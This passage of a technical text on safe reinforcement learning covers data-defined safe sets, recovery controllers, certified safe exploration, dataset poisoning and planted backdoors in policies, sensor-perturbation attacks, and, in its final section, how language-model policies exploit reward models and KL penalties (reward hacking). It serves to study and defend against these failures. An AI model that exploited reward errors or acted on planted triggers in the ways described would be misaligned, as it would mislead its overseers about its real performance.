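With forgetting, SimplePointBot learned an optimal policy from 25 demonstrations instead of 125. SimpleVelocityBot learned to reach the goal from 125 demonstrations, which it had not done without forgetting. Quessy and colleagues did not tune the two settings and expect that other values could work better.

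These results measure reward, but the paper does not count collisions during online training, so the effect of forgetting on safety is unknown. Forgetting could make training less safe, because the return doesn't record whether a run hit the block. The rule can delete a collision along with a harmless run that timed out, and the classifier that predicts constraint violations then loses an example it needs. The robot may have to collide again to replace that example.

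Quessy and colleagues argue that forgetting also makes the dynamics model and the constraint classifier more accurate, but they don't measure this separately. A safer version would delete unsuccessful runs only from the data for the safe set and the value function, and would still train the dynamics model and the constraint classifier on all the data.

The variety of the demonstrations matters as well as their number. In another experiment, Quessy and colleagues trained SimplePointBot on 200 demonstrations, half reaching the goal and half breaking the constraint. Demonstrations from hand-written controllers gave the fastest start. With demonstrations from a program that learned varied behaviours on its own, the robot took longer to learn but had a larger safe set after 50 online episodes. The program needed 4 million steps of practice, including collisions, so it is only practical in a simulator.

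### A limit that grows on a schedule

Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, widen the region on a fixed timetable. They define it by the distance $D(s)$ from a single nominal posture, standing upright, which is like a data-defined set with one recorded state. A state is inside if $D(s) \le d$, and over $N$ training updates the limit grows as

$$d(u) = d_0 + \frac{u-1}{N}\,d_{\max}$$

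For the Go1, a simulated four-legged robot, $d_0$ is 0.05 and $d_{\max}$ is 0.15, so the limit rises to about 0.20. When the robot goes outside the limit, a separate recovery controller takes over and tries to bring it back to standing. The schedule widens the limit regardless of how well the recoveries are going, so safety depends on the recovery controller.

The distance for the Go1 combines its height error in metres with its roll and pitch in radians:

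$$D(s) = \sqrt{(z-0.3)^2 + \text{roll}^2 + \text{pitch}^2}$$

A limit of 0.20 allows a height error of 20 centimetres or a tilt of 11 degrees. Daneshmand and colleagues point out that each distance mixes metres and radians in one norm, so the limits for different robots are not comparable. They also state that their formula for the Ant, another four-legged robot, gives tilt very little weight. An Ant lying on its side is only 0.014 from upright by that formula, the same distance as an upright Ant that is 1.4 centimetres too low. The Ant's final limit of about 0.4 therefore restricts almost only height.

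For HalfCheetah, the final limit is about 2.0, but the robot counts as fallen before its distance reaches 1.65. For roughly the last fifth of training, the region therefore contains every state in which the robot has not fallen, so the recovery controller no longer intervenes.

### Learning from mixed behaviour

While the recovery controller is active, the data no longer come from the policy alone. A standard policy gradient method would treat the controller's actions as the policy's own. SafeExplorer leaves those steps out of the update but keeps their consequences:

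$$\nabla J^{\text{mix}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_t \mathbf{1}[D(s_t)\le d]\;\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big)\, R\Big]$$

$J^{\text{mix}}$ is the average return of the policy and the recovery controller together, and $R$ is the return of the whole run. Suppose the policy acts at steps 1 and 4 and the controller acts at steps 2 and 3. The probability of the run is a product of factors for all four actions and for the dynamics. Changing the policy changes only the factors for steps 1 and 4, so only those factors contribute terms to the gradient. $R$ still includes the rewards received after the recovery.

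Daneshmand and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased for the return of the mixed behaviour. Importance sampling, the usual correction for data from another controller, needs the probability density of that controller's actions, which a deterministic controller doesn't have. The complete algorithm is not exactly unbiased, because it uses PPO's approximations and adds a term that makes the policy copy actions from successful recoveries.

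The table gives the average number of falls over ten training runs. The last column also includes falls from training the recovery controller.

| Robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Falls while training the recovery controller | Reduction in total falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 168 | 21-fold |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 17,723 | 2.0-fold |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 5,469 | 2.8-fold |

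Without the recovery controller's own falls, the reductions are 255-fold, 43-fold and 21-fold. These larger figures are fair if a controller already exists or many projects share it. SafeExplorer's reward matched or exceeded PPO's on every robot. On the Ant, the constrained algorithm CPO had 838 falls, about as few as SafeExplorer, but its reward was 1,153 compared with 2,698.

The growing limit clearly helped on HalfCheetah and the Ant. With a fixed limit, HalfCheetah fell between 1,400 and 5,000 times, depending on the limit. With the limit fixed at a quarter of its final value, the Ant fell only 4 times, but its reward of 990 is about what it would get for standing still for all 1,000 steps. With the limit at its final value from the start, the Ant fell 25,700 times. On the Go1, a limit fixed at half the final value was safer than the growing limit, with 390 falls and nearly the same reward.

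Growing the set gradually was not enough by itself. The Ant fell about 35,000 times when training used the same schedule but did not copy successful recoveries. Its recovery controller failed in 8.7 percent of interventions, so the policy had to learn to stay upright without help. The Go1 still needed its controller on about 5 percent of steps at the end of training, and its reward was 11 percent lower without the controller. The recovery controller should therefore normally stay active after training, like a safety filter. All these results are from simulation, where 8 million steps for one Ant correspond to about 111 hours of robot time.

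### Growth with a certificate

SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, keeps a safe set of policy settings, such as a controller's gains, instead of states. It adds a setting only when earlier measurements imply that the setting is safe. To decide this, it applies the margin-over-sensitivity rule to a cautious statistical estimate of each tested setting's margin.

Suppose the cart approaches the wall at a constant speed $v$ and brakes fully at 8 metres. The setting is $v$, and the true margin is $2 - v^2/2$ metres, although the program doesn't know this formula. It knows only that the margin changes by at most 2 metres for each m/s. The set then grows as follows if measurements are exact:

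| Tested speed | Measured margin | New certified limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 m/s | 1.50 m | 1.75 m/s |
| 1.75 m/s | 0.47 m | 1.98 m/s |
| 1.98 m/s | 0.03 m | 2.00 m/s |

The steps get smaller as the margin shrinks, and the set never passes the true limit of 2 m/s. If each measurement could be wrong by 0.2 metres, the program would subtract 0.2 metres from every margin, and the set would stop growing at about 1.90 m/s. More accurate measurements would let the set grow closer to 2 m/s.

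SafeOpt tests only settings already in its safe set. It picks the setting with the most uncertain estimate from those that might be the best or might certify new settings as safe. The designer has to supply a safe starting setting and assumptions about how smoothly safety varies.

### Safe regions with unsafe ground between them

This kind of growth can't cross a gap between two safe regions. Suppose a setting controls how far to the left or right of a pillar the robot drives. Passing at least half a metre to either side is safe, but passing any closer causes a collision. If the search starts on the left, the margin and the certified steps both shrink to zero as it approaches half a metre from the pillar. The program therefore never tests the right-hand side, even if that route is much better.

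The robot would not have to drive through the pillar to switch routes, because it could simply start the next run with a different setting. What it lacks is evidence that the other setting is safe. Baumann and colleagues use this distinction in GoSafe, which extends SafeOpt by watching the robot's state during each run and intervening if necessary. It searches in three stages:

1. It runs SafeOpt from the usual starting state until it can neither enlarge the set nor find a likely improvement.
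2. It also varies the starting state. This produces pairs of a starting state and a setting that is safe from there, so the program learns which setting can serve as a backup policy in which states.
3. It tries settings that have no certificate, starting from known states. If the robot reaches the border of the known states, a backup setting takes over.

If a run finishes without an intervention, GoSafe adds its setting to the safe set and returns to the first stage to explore around that setting. An interrupted run may have been harmless, so GoSafe can repeat it once the set of known states has grown.

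Baumann and colleagues prove that GoSafe avoids failures with high probability throughout the search. It also finds a nearly optimal setting if the best policy's path never touches the border of the states that GoSafe can learn to recover from. GoSafe can therefore jump between separate groups of settings, but only if the robot's path stays among states with a known backup. In the pillar example, GoSafe may first have to extend this set of states around the back of the pillar, and someone has to place the robot there.

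The hardware test used a Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to a rotating arm, and the program tuned two control gains. After 20 ordinary SafeOpt tests and 100 tests from other starting states, the third stage found a second safe region. Its best controller was slightly better than the best one in the first region. Most third-stage runs ended early when the backup controller took over, and the pole never fell. A search method that allows failures found a similarly good controller in 28 tests in one run and 18 in another, with 10 and 7 failures. GoSafe avoided those failures but needed many more tests. Baumann and colleagues set the width of the confidence bounds by hand and simplified the search, so the result supports the method, but the test did not meet every condition of the proof.

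### Widening the set of allowed policies

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent use a wider range of policies as its model of the dynamics improves. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws $M$ versions of the dynamics that are compatible with what it knows. It allows a policy only if the policy meets a tightened cost budget in every version:

$$J_c(\pi, f^m) \le d - \Delta \qquad \text{for } m = 1, \dots, M$$

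$J_c$ is the expected total cost, $d$ is the budget, and Δ is an allowance for the difference between the closest version and the real system. Suppose the budget is 5, Δ is 1, and a fast policy has predicted costs of 2, 3 and 7 in three versions. SBSRL rejects this policy. If new data show that the third version was too pessimistic and lower its prediction to 3.5, SBSRL allows the policy.

To collect useful data, SBSRL requires each policy to visit states where the model is uncertain enough. The requirement has no effect if the policy with the highest predicted reward already meets it. When no allowed policy meets it, exploration ends and the algorithm returns the best allowed policy.

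Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent uses during training stays within the expected-cost budget, although individual runs can exceed it. They also prove that exploration ends after a finite number of episodes and yields a nearly optimal policy. But this policy is nearly optimal only among those connected to the starting policy by a continuous path of sufficiently safe policies, so SBSRL has the same difficulty with gaps as SafeOpt.

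The proof's assumptions include a known bound $B$ on how far the real dynamics differ from the initial model, and a starting policy that is safe for all dynamics within a corresponding range. The number of sampled versions of the dynamics it requires can be very large. For a system with four state variables, $B$ = 2 and 95 percent confidence, the formula gives at least 8,900, before accounting for how close one of them must be to the real dynamics. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice, but the proof doesn't cover those smaller numbers.

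SBSRL stayed within the safety limit throughout training and reached nearly optimal reward in two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. A version that checked only the average model exceeded the limit in both tasks. Vignola and colleagues also trained a real remote-controlled race car to drive around a tyre, starting from a model and policy based on recorded drives. For the car, they used neural networks instead of the statistical model used in the proof. In three repetitions, the car improved on the original policy's reward and stayed within its safety limit. That limit applied to the kinetic energy lost in collisions, so the car could meet it without avoiding every contact.

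### A procedure for widening the set

The following steps suit a designer who has a backup policy but no certificate for new states.

1. Store the original set separately, and save a copy before each change. Online data should not remove a demonstrated state just because later runs missed the goal. If the agent starts to stay at its starting point, restore the original set and record more demonstrations.
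2. Widen only when the reward has levelled off and the agent spends much of its time near the boundary.
3. Test the backup policy at the proposed new boundary first, in a simulator or with the robot secured. If 299 representative recoveries in a row succeed, the failure rate there is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence.
4. Add states only from runs that ended safely, and leave out the last part of each run because harm can be delayed. Where chance matters, require repeated visits.
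5. If the designer knows the margin and the sensitivity, use them to set the radius around each new state, with an allowance for delay. Otherwise, widen in small steps. In a test with the Ant, four large jumps led to 5.5 times as many falls as steady growth, where each update widened the limit by about a thousandth of its final size.
6. Return to the previous set after any failure that starts in the new part. Also do so if recoveries fail clearly more often than in the test. At a true failure rate of 1 percent, four or more failures in 100 recoveries would happen by chance less than 2 percent of the time.
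7. Keep the failed runs when undoing a change. Without them, the program may add the same states again.

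## Testing the set, and how it fails under change and attack

A set defined by data can wrongly reject safe states, which lowers reward, or wrongly accept dangerous ones, which leads to harm. A single accuracy figure combines these errors, so the designer should measure each error rate separately, with its own data.

### Two error rates

To measure how often the set rejects safe behaviour, the designer records new runs by the demonstrator and counts how many leave the set. The designer must not have used these runs to build the set or calibrate θ. If 5 of 100 runs leave, the rejection rate is about 5 percent per run.

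To measure how often the set accepts dangerous states, the designer needs examples of states that lead to failure, which safe runs don't provide, however many there are. In a simulator, a program can label a state by testing whether the best available recovery controller avoids failure from it, much as Pham and colleagues do. On real hardware, the designer has to rely on recorded accidents and near misses.

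The dangerous test states should lie close to the recordings, for example within 2θ. Almost any rule rejects a cart moving at 10 m/s, so even a bad boundary would score well on a test full of such states.

Suppose the simulator produces 300 independent dangerous states and the set accepts none of them. If the true acceptance rate were 1 percent, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 percent. The designer can therefore rule out rates above about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, but a rate just below 1 percent remains possible. If the set accepts one of the 300 states, this upper limit rises to about 1.6 percent, and if it accepts three, to about 2.6 percent.

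The trials must be independent. Three hundred states from ten crashes are closer to ten trials than to 300, because neighbouring states in one run are nearly the same. With ten trials and no accepted failure, the rate could still be as high as 26 percent. Trying several thresholds on the same test states also weakens the result. If the designer tests five thresholds and keeps one that accepted no failures, each test needs 99 percent confidence to give 95 percent overall, and the limit for 300 independent trials rises to 1.5 percent.

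A low acceptance rate for dangerous states can be misleading once a policy is trained. Suppose the set accepts only 1 percent of the dangerous states near its boundary, but those states form a shortcut. A policy that maximises reward may then pass through them in every run. The designer should repeat the test after training, using states from the policy's own runs.

### Checking the recordings and the policy

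The recordings may include unsafe runs, especially if they come from several sources. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) describes a program that limits how many of these runs get into the training data. The program scores whole runs, selects those with high scores and checks the selection against 200 randomly chosen runs labelled by whether they exceeded their cost budget. It certifies a selection only if the labels are strong enough evidence that at most 25 percent of the selected runs are unsafe. For example, if 30 of the 200 labelled runs belong to the strictest selection, it can certify that selection only if at most 4 of the 30 are unsafe. If more are unsafe, the program certifies nothing.

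The test covered 15 simulated tasks from a public collection of recorded runs introduced in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The program certified a selection of runs on four tasks. Policies that copied the selected runs, whether or not the selection was certified, kept their average cost within budget on 12 of the 15 tasks.

The guarantee limits the chance of a wrong certificate to 10 percent across all attempts, including those in which the program refuses to issue one. On one task, the program issued a certificate in fewer than 1 percent of repeated attempts, and all of those certificates were wrong. A certificate is therefore less trustworthy if the program rarely issues one for that kind of data.

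Training on mostly or even entirely safe runs also doesn't guarantee a safe policy. On a swimming task, only 14.5 percent of the selected runs were unsafe, but the policy trained on them had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. Even policies that copied only runs within budget exceeded the budget on 3 of 20 tasks. The designer therefore has to test the finished policy as well as the data.

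### What to log during training

A useful training log contains the number of exits and failures in each episode, the distance to the nearest recording at every step, and the share of steps spent near the boundary, for example beyond 0.9θ. The designer should look for failures with no exit before them, and also for many exits without failures, which suggest the set rejects safe states. If the typical distance grows during training, the policy is moving away from the states the designer tested most thoroughly.

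Time at the boundary matters because maximizing reward often moves the policy there. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) prove a related result for cost budgets. If some unsafe policy gets more reward than the best safe one, the best safe policy uses its entire budget.

Suppose the cost budget is 25, a cautious policy earns a reward of 100 at a cost of 10, and a reckless one earns 150 at a cost of 60. An agent that follows the reckless policy in 30 percent of episodes earns an average of 115 at an average cost of exactly 25. Because the agent could use any remaining budget to earn more by following the reckless policy more often, maximizing reward leaves no margin for sensor errors.

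The log should also give violations per step and the number of episodes that end early. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) disturbed the sensor readings of trained policies. In one drone task, larger disturbances raised the share of unsafe steps from 9 to 26 percent and the share of episodes that ended early from 4 to 94 percent. Because so many episodes ended early, the total cost per episode understated the damage.

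Average reward can be just as misleading. In a driving task from the same tests, it fell only from 256.5 to 246.7, while the number of speeding steps per episode rose from 0.01 to 11.9.

### When familiar states stop being safe

Worn brakes can make a data-defined set fail, just as they made the planner fail. If they slow the cart by only 0.5 m/s each second, it hits the wall even from the recorded state at 8 metres and 1.5 m/s. This state is at zero distance from the data, so the set includes it however small the threshold is. PI-SRL's parking car had the same problem when García and Fernández increased its steering noise.

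The designer can detect this change from prediction errors, but not from distance. A tenth of a second of full braking should reduce the cart's speed from 1.5 to 1.4 m/s. If the speed repeatedly falls only to 1.45 m/s, the brakes are weaker than they were in the recordings. A short brake test away from the wall before each shift would show this. The designer can then lower the permitted speed, which at the 8-metre mark means from 2 to 1.41 m/s.

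Tests under changed conditions should cover whole episodes, because small disturbances add up over a run, as *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

A push or a gust of wind can also carry a robot out of the recorded region. Offline methods usually don't train the policy there, so it may behave unpredictably and drift further away. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains a policy to return. The method adds noise to a recorded state and uses a learned model to predict where the policy's action leads from there. It then trains the policy to make the next state in the recording a more likely result.

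Recorded steps get more weight when they lead to more valuable states. With the method's weighting parameter at 1, a step that raises the value by 2 gets a weight of 7.4, while one that lowers it by 1 gets 0.37. But value here means future reward, not safety. If a vehicle's brakes have worn since the steps were recorded, the policy may return to states that are now dangerous.

### Hidden variables and new sequences

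A robot carrying a heavy load can have the same position and speed as an empty one but need much more room to stop. If the log omits the load, the set can't distinguish the two, just as SimpleVelocityBot's camera images couldn't distinguish fast robots from slow ones. To check for a missing variable, the designer can measure the distance from each known failure to the nearest safe recording. If that distance is often much smaller than θ, nearly identical states are leading to different outcomes, so the state probably lacks a variable and a smaller θ won't help much.

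The best remedy is to measure the missing variable. Sometimes the program can infer it from earlier readings. For example, it can calculate speed from two positions. If each position can be off by 1 centimetre and the readings are 0.1 seconds apart, the calculated speed can be off by 0.2 m/s. Taking the readings half a second apart reduces the error to 0.04 m/s, but the result lags when the speed changes quickly. If neither remedy works, the designer should assume the heaviest load.

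Familiar states can also form an unfamiliar sequence. Suppose each hard stop heats the brakes by 20 degrees, and they fail once they are 150 degrees hotter than normal. Every recorded run contains one hard stop. A policy that makes eight in quick succession visits only recorded positions and speeds, but its brakes fail on the eighth.

Haroon and Fleming found that the order of steps matters in practice. They trained policies using the true costs to give safe individual steps more weight, but two simulated robots still reached costs of 235 and 169 against a budget of 20. In a separate comparison, copying complete safe runs kept the cost within budget on 12 of 15 tasks, while copying shorter safe segments did so on only 2. Avoiding a hazard often takes several coordinated steps, and selecting steps individually can break up that sequence.

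One remedy is to compare short sequences instead of single states. But a sequence of ten states with two variables each contains 20 numbers, so covering the region takes far more recordings. If the designer knows which variable builds up over time, in this case brake temperature, adding it to the state takes fewer recordings than comparing sequences.

### One bad recording

The distance rule accepts any state that is close to at least one recording. So if someone adds an unsafe run to the data, by mistake or on purpose, the set accepts everything within θ of that run. With θ = 0.3 metres, a false run along a 3-metre line beside an open staircase adds about 2.1 square metres of floor to the set. Adding more good recordings does not remove this area.

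Requiring several nearby recordings helps only if they come from different runs. With recorded states 0.15 metres apart and θ at 0.39, a single false run can place five states within θ of the same point. A safer rule requires recordings from, say, three separate runs, preferably from different sources. But this rule excludes emergency manoeuvres that appear in only one run.

Attackers can add false data when datasets are open, and staying close to the data then offers little protection. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers a setting where anyone can contribute recordings. *CS-GBA* (2026) reports that altering 5 percent of a dataset can be enough to plant hidden harmful behaviour, even when the learning algorithm avoids unfamiliar actions.

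A small set of trusted recordings can help to find the false ones. Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, train a classifier to distinguish trusted runs from the main dataset. If it gives a run in the main dataset a probability $d$ of being trusted, the run gets the weight

$$w = \frac{d}{1-d}$$

with a minimum of 0.001 and a maximum of 2. A run with $d$ = 0.6 gets a weight of 1.5, and one with $d$ = 0.05 gets 0.05. The policy then copies the runs in proportion to their weights.

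The tests used four simulated robots, with the actions, states, transitions or rewards altered in part of the data. With up to 60 percent of runs altered, the weighted method kept more than 80 percent of its original performance, while plain copying lost performance roughly in proportion to the altered share. The theory covers fewer cases than the tests. Limiting the weights adds no error only if the maximum weight is at least 1 divided by the clean share, so a maximum of 2 covers cases where at least half the runs are clean. The method also performed well with every run altered, which is hard to explain because there were no clean runs to weight more heavily.

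Designers of a data-defined set have to remove suspicious runs completely rather than just give them low weights. The distance rule ignores weights, so a run with a weight of 0.001 still adds its whole neighbourhood to the set. Designers should also record the source of each run so that they can later remove every run from a bad source.

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, offer a guarantee that doesn't require finding the bad data. They train 50 policies and add random noise to the training updates, which limits how much a few runs can change the result. If the average reward on clean data is $J$, the reward after an attack of a given size is at least

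$$e^{-\varepsilon}(J - b\delta)$$

where $b$ is the highest possible reward, and ε and δ measure how strongly the altered runs can affect training. With $J$ = 16, ε = 0.5 and a negligible δ, the guaranteed reward is 9.7.

In the Atari game Freeway, the method guaranteed at least half the reward with 7.17 percent of the runs altered, or about 70 of 976. The paper gives 0.008 percent for an earlier method, but that would be less than one run in the same dataset, so the two percentages may not be directly comparable. The noise used for protection reduced the score on clean data from 20.1 to between 16.0 and 16.9. The guarantee covers only reward, so it doesn't limit collisions.

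*PNAct* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a policy from an outside supplier can pass ordinary safety tests and still act unsafely when a particular signal appears. A separate safety filter that the designer has built and checked is a better safeguard than more tests of the same kind.

### Disturbed sensor readings

A sensor error can make a dangerous state appear to be inside the set. Suppose the cart is at 8 metres and moving at 2.05 m/s, which is too fast to stop before the wall. If the sensor reads 1.85 m/s, the measured state is 0.35 from the recorded one at 1.5 m/s. That distance is less than the θ of 0.39, so the measured state counts as inside the set.

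If no reading is ever more than ε from the true state, the designer can accept only readings within θ − ε. Here ε is 0.2, so the threshold for readings becomes 0.19 and the set rejects the cart. If the recordings also contain errors, the designer has to subtract the largest of those errors from the threshold. These allowances shrink the set, so the designer should measure the rejection rate again. For a learned boundary, the calculation also needs a Lipschitz constant for the score.

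The policy can make mistakes even if the boundary allows for sensor errors. Liu, Guo and colleagues began the study of this problem for safe reinforcement learning in 2022, using simulated cars, drones and walking robots. Their policies had almost no safety violations when the readings were accurate. Worst-case errors of limited size raised one car policy's violation cost from 0.16 to 184 per episode, and also raised its reward from 561 to 625. Training with such errors reduced the cost under them to almost zero, but lowered the reward with accurate readings to about 500.

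Later tests cast doubt on this defence. Fan and colleagues found that an attacker with 20 recorded safe runs and practice in a similar environment could choose harmful disturbances without access to the policy. The table shows the average safety cost per episode under these disturbances for policies trained in different ways.

| Training | Car in a circle | Drone in a circle | Drone on a straight course |
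|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Random sensor noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Errors chosen to raise the cost | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Penalty for changing actions after such errors | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |

The last defence worked best here, although Liu, Guo and colleagues had found it less reliable than training with harmful errors. The newer tests used larger disturbances and only one trained policy for each combination of task and defence, so they don't show which of the two is better. On the straight drone course, the last defence also reduced the reward without disturbances from 1,137 to 553.

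A simpler defence is to keep a larger margin. In another car task, policies that drove more slowly had no violations under moderate disturbances, and far fewer than the undefended policy under strong ones. Their reward was 7 to 15 percent lower when the readings were accurate.

Fan and colleagues also tested a small real robot on an indoor track by altering the encoded camera image and motion readings that its policy received. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs, but in none of the 5 runs with random disturbances within the same limits. Testing with random noise alone can therefore miss serious weaknesses. Real errors can also persist, as with a miscalibrated speedometer, so tests should include errors that last for many steps. *TCRL* (2026) trains policies against disturbances related over time, using an estimate of the worst-case cost.

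Keeping the recordings private gives only limited protection, because in simulation, recordings from a different policy for the same task were about as useful to the attacker as the originals. Independent sensors can also be checked against each other. If the camera and the wheel sensors give speeds that differ by more than their known errors, the backup policy should take over.

### A related method for language models

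Developers of language models use demonstrations in another way. They first train a model to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning to make its answers score higher. The score often comes from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. Because the policy may exploit errors in this score, developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, the *reference policy*. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective:

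$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and β the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new policy's answers. If the policy raises the probability of a word from 1 to 50 percent, that word contributes log 50 ≈ 3.9 *nats* whenever the policy picks it.

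This penalty has no boundary. The best policy under it gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer once in a million times, that answer scores 2 points higher than every other answer, and β is 0.2. The exponential then multiplies the answer's odds by about 22,000, so the best policy gives it about 2 percent of the time. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) concludes more generally that if the reference model sometimes gives bad outputs, so does the best policy under the penalty. A strictly enforced set of states would exclude such an outcome however high its score. Both ideas appear in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026), which defines safety state by state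 and describes limits on how far a policy may depart from recorded behaviour.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, identify a deeper problem. The penalty keeps the policy close to a model of human behaviour, not to human behaviour itself. Suppose people never press a certain button, but the model gives pressing it a small probability because the data can't rule it out. A policy that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model, even though its divergence from human behaviour is infinite.

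The difference matters most in new situations. A careful predictor should give some probability to people behaving differently after an event that has never happened before, especially if a short program can describe the new behaviour, as it can for "maximise the score from now on". If adding this switch makes the program 20 bits longer, the longer program still gets about a millionth of the original's weight. The policy can then make the same switch while adding only about 20 bits, or 14 nats, to its total divergence from the predictor, however long the new behaviour lasts.

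Cohen and colleagues prove this for an idealised predictor that considers every computable explanation. More training data helps only by making simple new events rarer, and it does so extremely slowly.

Another experiment used the language model Mixtral as a student and a trained policy as its teacher. The teacher earned more reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Its total divergence from the original Mixtral could not exceed 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

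With 20 nats of divergence, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then stayed silent too, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came early in the conversation, and continuing the silence added little. With 10 nats, the teacher adopted this strategy only partly. Another language model compared transcripts and preferred the original Mixtral to the 20-nat teacher in 89 percent of cases and to the 10-nat teacher in 85 percent.

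The experiment supports the claim that a policy can switch, with little penalty, to simple behaviour that people would rarely show. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test whether behaviour earning near-maximal reward generally has a simple description. Mixtral is also far from the idealised predictor in the proof.

Their proposed remedy is a more cautious reference policy, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of several plausible models of the demonstrator. If three models give an action probabilities of 20, 10 and 0 percent, the reference gives it 0. The remaining probability goes to asking a person for help. If the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, a policy that stays close to this reference also stays close to the demonstrator. Like a data-defined set with a backup policy, this rule hands over control in unfamiliar situations, whereas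 an ordinary reference model still produces actions there. Nobody yet knows how to compute a faithful version for large language models.

Later evidence also suggests that the penalty offers limited protection. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained policies on scores from one language model and then had a stronger one judge them. All the policies exploited the first judge in similar ways at penalty strengths from 0.001 to 0.1. This agrees with Cohen and colleagues' warning but doesn't show that their explanation is right. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adds that when the reference policy is poor, a strong penalty limits performance and a weak one allows exploitation.

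*DAPO* (2025) leaves out the penalty when training a model to solve problems step by step, because the model has to move far from its starting point. It also replaces the learned score with a check of whether the final answer is correct. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that other recent systems omit the penalty too. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective discourages the policy from exploiting errors in the reward, so the reward has to be reliable.
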